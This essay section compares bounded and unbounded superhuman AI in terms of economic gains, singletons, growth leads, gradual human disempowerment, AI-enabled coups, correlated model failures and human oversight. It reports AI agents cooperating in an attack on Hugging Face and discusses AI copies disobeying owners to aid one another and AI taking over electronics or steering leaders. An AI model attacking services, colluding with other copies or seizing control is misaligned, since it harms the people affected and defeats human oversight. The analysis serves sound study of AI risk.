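Suppose that workers receive 60% of national income, roughly the figure in many rich countries, and that AI triples output while their share falls to 10%. For every $100 the economy produced before, workers got $60 and owners got $40. Now it produces $300, of which owners get $270 and workers get $30, half their earlier income. A tax of one-ninth of the owners' income, paid out to the workers, would bring them back to $60. That tax is small compared with the gain, but someone would need the power to collect it from the owners.

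A ceiling on capability would affect which owners profit. If the leading models all ended up at about the same level, competition would push the price of using a model down towards the cost of running it. Customers would gain, and so would the owners of scarce inputs such as chip factories and electricity. If one developer's system instead kept pulling further ahead, that developer could charge customers nearly as much as the advantage was worth to them. A ceiling therefore makes it less likely that most of the profit would go to a single company, though it could still go to a fairly small number of investors.

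Ordinary savers can now buy shares in Anthropic, one of the leading developers, on the stock market. This is a risky way to insure against losing a job, and it is not available to people without savings. TechRadar reports serious doubts about whether Anthropic's revenue will ever cover its debts and says the company is set to receive a junk rating in the bond market.

### How little has changed so far

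Smith thinks superhuman AI has in a sense already arrived, and is struck by how little it has changed the world. In the Asia Times essay, he observes that most people use AI daily but still commute, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck much as before. When he wrote, employment had not been greatly disrupted, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing.

Figures published since then are mostly consistent with his view. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey found in the same month that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%. The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar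 and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they saw no widespread displacement.

Software shows the bottleneck more directly. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If we use the top figure and assume that coding is now 2.8 times as fast, the bottleneck sum implies that coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. The calculation is rough because more code doesn't always mean more useful code, but it suggests that design, review and testing already hold programmers up more than writing code does.

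These figures are still poor evidence about a world of moderately superhuman systems. Most American firms don't use AI yet, and the best experts still match or beat today's systems at much intellectual work. A moderately superhuman AI could also speed up design, review and testing, since these are intellectual work. Firms also take time to reorganise around a new technology. Factories had electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories to suit the motors.

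If delay is the main reason, companies that adopted AI early should pull steadily ahead of the rest, and software releases should start to catch up with coding. If the bottleneck is something AI can't speed up, such as customers' limited demand for new software, both gaps will stay roughly the same even as the models improve.

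## Power and human control in a bounded and an unbounded world

Many modestly superhuman systems might eventually produce much of the wealth that people expect from a godlike one, but the two worlds would probably divide power very differently. A godlike system could overrule everybody, so the unbounded scenario seems to lead to one dominant power. In the bounded scenario, power seems more likely to be spread among many systems, since each would have rivals about as capable as itself. Power could still become concentrated there, because a small lead can grow into a large one and a million copies of one model might act as a single party.

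### One power or many

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. The agency could be a democratic world government, a world dictator or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have already grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations.

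Godlike AI would make a singleton much more likely. By definition, no opponent can stop a godlike system, so two hostile ones can't exist at the same time. To stay dominant, the first one (or its owner) only has to prevent a second from appearing.

Whether it has time to do so depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the amount of work AI can do doubles every *D* months, and the nearest rival is *L* months behind. The leader's AI can then do 2^(*L*/*D*) times as much as the rival's. With a three-month lead, that is about 1.2 times as much if doubling takes a year, 8 times if it takes a month, and roughly 8,000 times if it takes a week. The leader also has to turn this advantage into control before the rival catches up. Winning elections or buying up an industry takes years, so a lead of a few months would be enough only if AI had much quicker methods.

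If AI reaches a natural ceiling, the leader's AI stops improving and a rival three months behind matches it three months later. A limit set by agreement, such as the one OpenAI proposed, gives less protection against a lasting lead, because a party that secretly broke it could start pulling ahead again.

Rivals can also combine. If the leader has 30% of the world's AI capacity and five others have 14% each, any three of them together have more than the leader. European states formed alliances in the eighteenth century to stop any one of them from dominating the continent.

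A world with many powers, which Bostrom calls multipolar, would not necessarily be fair or stable. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's guide to his chapter on such worlds, explains that they are harder to predict than a singleton, a world with one dominant power, because the outcome depends on how the parties interact. For example, if every new digital mind received a share of a common pool, the population would probably grow until resources ran short, and programs can multiply far faster than people. A commenter adds that it would be hard to let everyone vote, let nearly everyone reproduce and still stop people from buying elections; if digital minds could vote, a rich candidate could pay to create ten million supporters overnight.

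Intelligence wouldn't necessarily stop the parties from harming one another. Two fishing fleets may both know they are emptying the sea, but if either stops, the other takes the remaining fish. A singleton could enforce a catch limit on both. Bostrom sees this ability to solve global coordination problems, including arms races, as the main reason to want a good singleton. The main danger is that a bad singleton ruins a whole civilisation, with no better-run state left to overtake it, take in its refugees or inspire reform.

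### How a modest lead could become decisive

*What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, a 2010 LessWrong essay, considers an AI that reaches a hardware or software limit before its power becomes arbitrarily large. In the essay's illustration, the supercomputers of the day perform 10²⁰ operations a second, and working out what humanity would want after long reflection takes 10³⁶. An AI stuck at 10²⁵ would fall short of that goal by a factor of a hundred billion, but might still take control of much of the world's electronics or steer its political leaders. It would also be a hundred thousand times faster than those supercomputers, which is not a modest gain. According to the essay, these numbers may be off by many orders of magnitude.

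The essay's more general argument is that an AI that controls its own computers and factories may grow faster as it gets larger. The first AI to reach a given size would then outgrow its rivals.

Whether this happens depends on how growth responds to size. If every party doubles in size each year, one that starts 10% ahead of a rival stays 10% ahead. But if the growth rate rises in proportion to size, as in Ord's equation when *r* is 2, the lead widens. By the time the rival has grown tenfold, the leader has grown a hundredfold and is 11 times as large as the rival.

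Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies this reasoning to the country that leads in AI. If economic growth keeps accelerating for long enough, the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. Forethought concludes that the country could do this only if it tried hard. It would have to keep its technology from spreading, for instance, and other countries might intervene before it got far ahead.

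Robots that build more robots would be enough for all of this, without godlike AI. A ceiling on intelligence equalises the quality of each side's AI but not the quantity. If two countries have equally good models and one has four times as many chips, that country can run four times as many copies.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* similarly distinguishes between catching up in capability and catching up economically, since rivals can do the first without the second. So the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 did not show that no one could keep a lead in AI, although many people concluded this because R1 seemed to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to RAND, an American research organisation, the debate about whether early leads in AI last has often relied on competing intuitions.

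How fast technology spreads is probably the most important unknown. Suppose a rival needs six months to copy a new method, because spies and engineers still work at human speed. If AI lets the leader make progress at ten times the normal rate, the rival is always five years of normal progress behind. A ceiling would eventually let the rival catch up, because the leader would run out of new methods to find. In the bounded scenario, the danger of a singleton is therefore greatest while the leader approaches the ceiling and shortly afterwards.

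### When copies act as one

A world with many AI systems could still have only one power. Bostrom notes that many separate agents could form a singleton if they all came to hold fundamentally the same values. Copies of one model seem the obvious candidates, since they have the same weights and so start with the same dispositions.

But identical copies of a model can have conflicting goals. Copies that all aim to rid the world of malaria share a goal and have no reason to oppose each other. If the model's aim is instead to complete whatever task it is given, copies with conflicting instructions are rivals. For example, one copy could bargain hard for the buyer of a house while another bargains for the seller.

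Ten thousand copies that reliably do what one company tells them are tools, and their power belongs to the company. But if copies would disobey their owners to help one another, they are allies, and dividing them among a hundred owners would give little protection. Copies can also diverge as they form different memories. After a year, one in a hospital and one in an army will know different things and may judge matters differently, unless they regularly share what they have learned.

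The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 seem to have cooperated out of convenience. One of them reasoned that helping another agent wouldn't benefit its own task but might produce a method they could all use. The agents also suspected an impostor among them, because anyone could post on their message board. They don't appear to have regarded themselves as parts of one mind, yet hundreds joined the attack. Copies can therefore be dangerous together even if they share no goal beyond the job at hand.

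*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a LessWrong post by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity, disputes the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. The post describes billions of emulations of a few of the author's friends, who are clever, kind and good at working in teams. Running at a hundred times human speed, the emulations would soon surpass humanity in science, economic output and military strength. Together they would meet the book's definition of superintelligence, much as Karnofsky's copies would, but the author thinks they would probably not kill everyone.

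The author then replaces the emulations with AI systems of similar ability and character, and thinks developers might be able to build these with current methods. Each copy would be too weak to overpower even a large company, so people could study it safely before running billions. To keep the collective's values from drifting, its members could switch off every copy after 20 years of its own experience and keep most copies under one year old. At a hundred times human speed, those limits would be about 73 days and less than four days of calendar time, so most of the population would always be close to the version people had tested.

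The author concedes that the plan would still carry a worryingly high chance of disaster. A commenter objects that a civilisation of human-level systems can go wrong in ways that a single system can't, and might build something far more powerful and hostile. The author also expects developers to move on to smarter and more unified minds rather than wait for such a collective to do its work. A natural ceiling would weaken the last two worries, because nobody could build a mind far above the copies. But the collective would remain, and whoever controlled it could rule the world even if no member were much smarter than the best human experts.

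### Losing influence step by step

People could also lose control without any system or country defeating them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the American economy, and consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, people can still vote and buy things, but they lose the leverage they had when they were needed.

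Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that harmed everyone who adopted it. The researchers also think AI could find the most persuasive or addictive ideas much faster than societies learn to resist them.

Attempts to fix one part of the problem could make another worse. If AI takes over most jobs, a government could tax its owners and pay every citizen an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people stay prosperous but have little say, and an extreme one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Either could happen simply because AI is better value than people, as it normally would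 be in the bounded scenario, even if it doesn't seek power and isn't much smarter than they are.

States that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what to expect. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela to argue that governments neglect people whose labour they don't need, and recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. It claims that most citizens of these states live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their citizens are fairly well off by world standards but have little political power, which is close to the mild outcome. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive the change, although Norway still needed its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

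The loss might begin before AI can replace anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If a newspaper's remaining editors accept nearly all of an assistant's suggestions because that lets them publish more articles, the newspaper may come to reflect the assistant's judgment more than theirs, and a rival where people write everything will go out of business.

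Giving up control of a decision matters much less if people can take it back. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only when they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A city that lets AI run its buses can still stop using the AI if some of its staff know how to run the buses themselves. Twenty years later, when those staff have retired and the timetable depends on other AI systems, the city council may still have the legal authority to stop using the AI but no practical way to do it.

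*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of company for AI agents, replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true at first, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep respecting those powers once they no longer needed voters.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a more detailed reply. People will still own capital after they stop earning wages, and AI can invest it for them. Governments can tax AI systems' income, and human customers will still decide which cultural products sell. A small elite might well end up with most of the power, but it is hard to see why heads of state and the chief executives of AI companies would let themselves lose it too. If the AI was aligned, they would have honest AI advisers to warn them. There would also be few enough of them to strike a deal. The post guesses that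 the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good for people, and that a slow problem leaves time to respond.

A rebuttal, *Also very rough response*, says that much of this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does roughly what its developer wants, aligned AI could still leave everyone without influence. If it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, that would largely remove this danger, but also almost every other danger from AI.

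*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how the worst case might happen. In a world with about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, people might come to prefer AI that flatters them, adopt beliefs that justify giving it more control, and dismiss anyone who warns them. But this would require many people to ignore their own interests for a long time, including some with a great deal to lose.

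Both sides mostly agree that people without capital or high office would lose leverage, but disagree about whether anyone else would keep it. That disagreement may matter little to most people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI levelled off while some important work, such as nursing or policing, still needed people, they would keep some bargaining power. They would have much less protection if AI levelled off only after surpassing the best experts.

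### Arms races and seizures of power

States would have a strong reason to hand military decisions to AI. If a missile arrives in four minutes and a human commander needs three minutes to understand the situation, a rival that lets AI decide has an advantage. Each side might prefer to keep people in charge but would find it hard to do so unless the other side did too.

The case for racing to build the best AI depends on whether AI's abilities have a limit. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that if progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive, which would justify enormous spending. If AI turns out to be "bounded and jagged", with limits and uneven abilities, a country gains more by putting existing AI to use. But governments have to choose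 before they know which is true. A government that saw only a 10% chance of losing everything to the winner might still spend as if the race were decisive. Anthropic argues that democracies should build the most capable systems first, because authoritarian governments could use AI for repression and to gain a military advantage. A rival government that believes the danger lies in democracies getting there first has the same reason to hurry.

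The bounded scenario could begin with the same race as the unbounded one. After AI levelled off, the competition would probably shift to chips, power stations and weapons. That race would have no natural end, because each side could always build more.

A small group could also use AI labour to seize power within a country. Dictators have depended on generals, police officers and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order or change sides. If obedient AI copies did these jobs, a leader would need the loyalty of far fewer people. The copies would only have to be as good as competent officials, so a ceiling on AI ability above human level would not protect against this.

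Dividing control of the copies and training them to refuse plainly illegal orders would help. The plotters would also take a risk, because they would have to trust the AI with enough power to overthrow a government and would have few people left to watch it.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

In a bounded world, thousands of institutions might rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious dispensing error on a given day. If the errors are independent, on a typical day about ten hospitals have one, and the others can take their urgent patients. If all 1,000 use one model with the same hidden fault, nothing may go wrong for 99 days, and then every hospital fails on the hundredth. The average number of errors is the same, but on that day no hospital can take another's urgent patients.

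*The IABIED statement is not literally true* acknowledges that bad behaviour might spread through a collective if one input could corrupt every copy. It suggests giving each copy slightly different filters, so that some copies would catch what others missed. Using models from several companies would be a stronger precaution, although even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A world with many owners and one popular model could therefore be nearly as exposed to a single error as a world with a singleton.

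### Warnings and second chances

The greatest advantage of a bounded world is probably that people could learn from failures. Before language models, hardly anyone predicted what they would be like, and much of the earlier research on controlling AI doesn't obviously apply to them. Developers found methods that work reasonably well by trying them on weaker models first. If capability then stayed at about the same level for years, developers could keep improving those methods on the systems that mattered. In an unbounded world, the first serious failure might involve a system that nobody could correct.

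A slow decline in human influence might give no clear warning, because output would rise and services would improve while fewer decisions depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to measure the decline directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Governments would still have to act on the figures, against the wishes of companies that were doing well.

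With many systems in use, a dangerous one could also be outnumbered. Most societies survive having some criminals because other people can usually stop them. AI systems could monitor one another in the same way, and owners could replace faulty models. These checks work only if defence is about as easy as attack. One system that released a deadly virus could do permanent damage even if a million others tried to stop it, and systems with the same blind spots might not notice the danger in time.

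People could probably also follow some of a modestly superhuman system's work. Its plan for a bridge might resemble an exceptionally good colleague's, so a human engineer could test the main assumptions even if she couldn't have designed the bridge herself. A godlike system's plan might rest on physics that nobody understood. Even in the modest case, though, she could check only a few plans a week, and a million copies of the system could produce more in an hour than her whole profession could read in a year. She would need other AI systems to pick out the plans she should check.

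| | Bounded scenario | Unbounded scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thinking is very fast, but many changes still wait for factories, experiments and laws | A small lead could become unbeatable within months or less |
| Number of actors | Probably many, unless one party owns most of the chips or the copies act together | Probably one in the end |
| Chance to correct mistakes | Repeated, if people notice the mistake and can still reverse it | Perhaps none after a system becomes godlike |
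| Typical failure | People gradually lose influence, a small group seizes power, or an arms race leads to war | One system or its owner imposes bad aims on everyone |
| Role left to people | Owners, voters, customers and supervisors, with less leverage than today | Whatever the singleton allows |

Many precautions against a hostile AI also make a world of many powers more likely. Better computer security, for example, would hinder an AI that tried to take over, but it would hinder a well-behaved AI that tried to stop a dangerous rival just as much. This side effect is welcome if a singleton would be bad, but regrettable if competition would slowly push people aside and developers could make a singleton benevolent.
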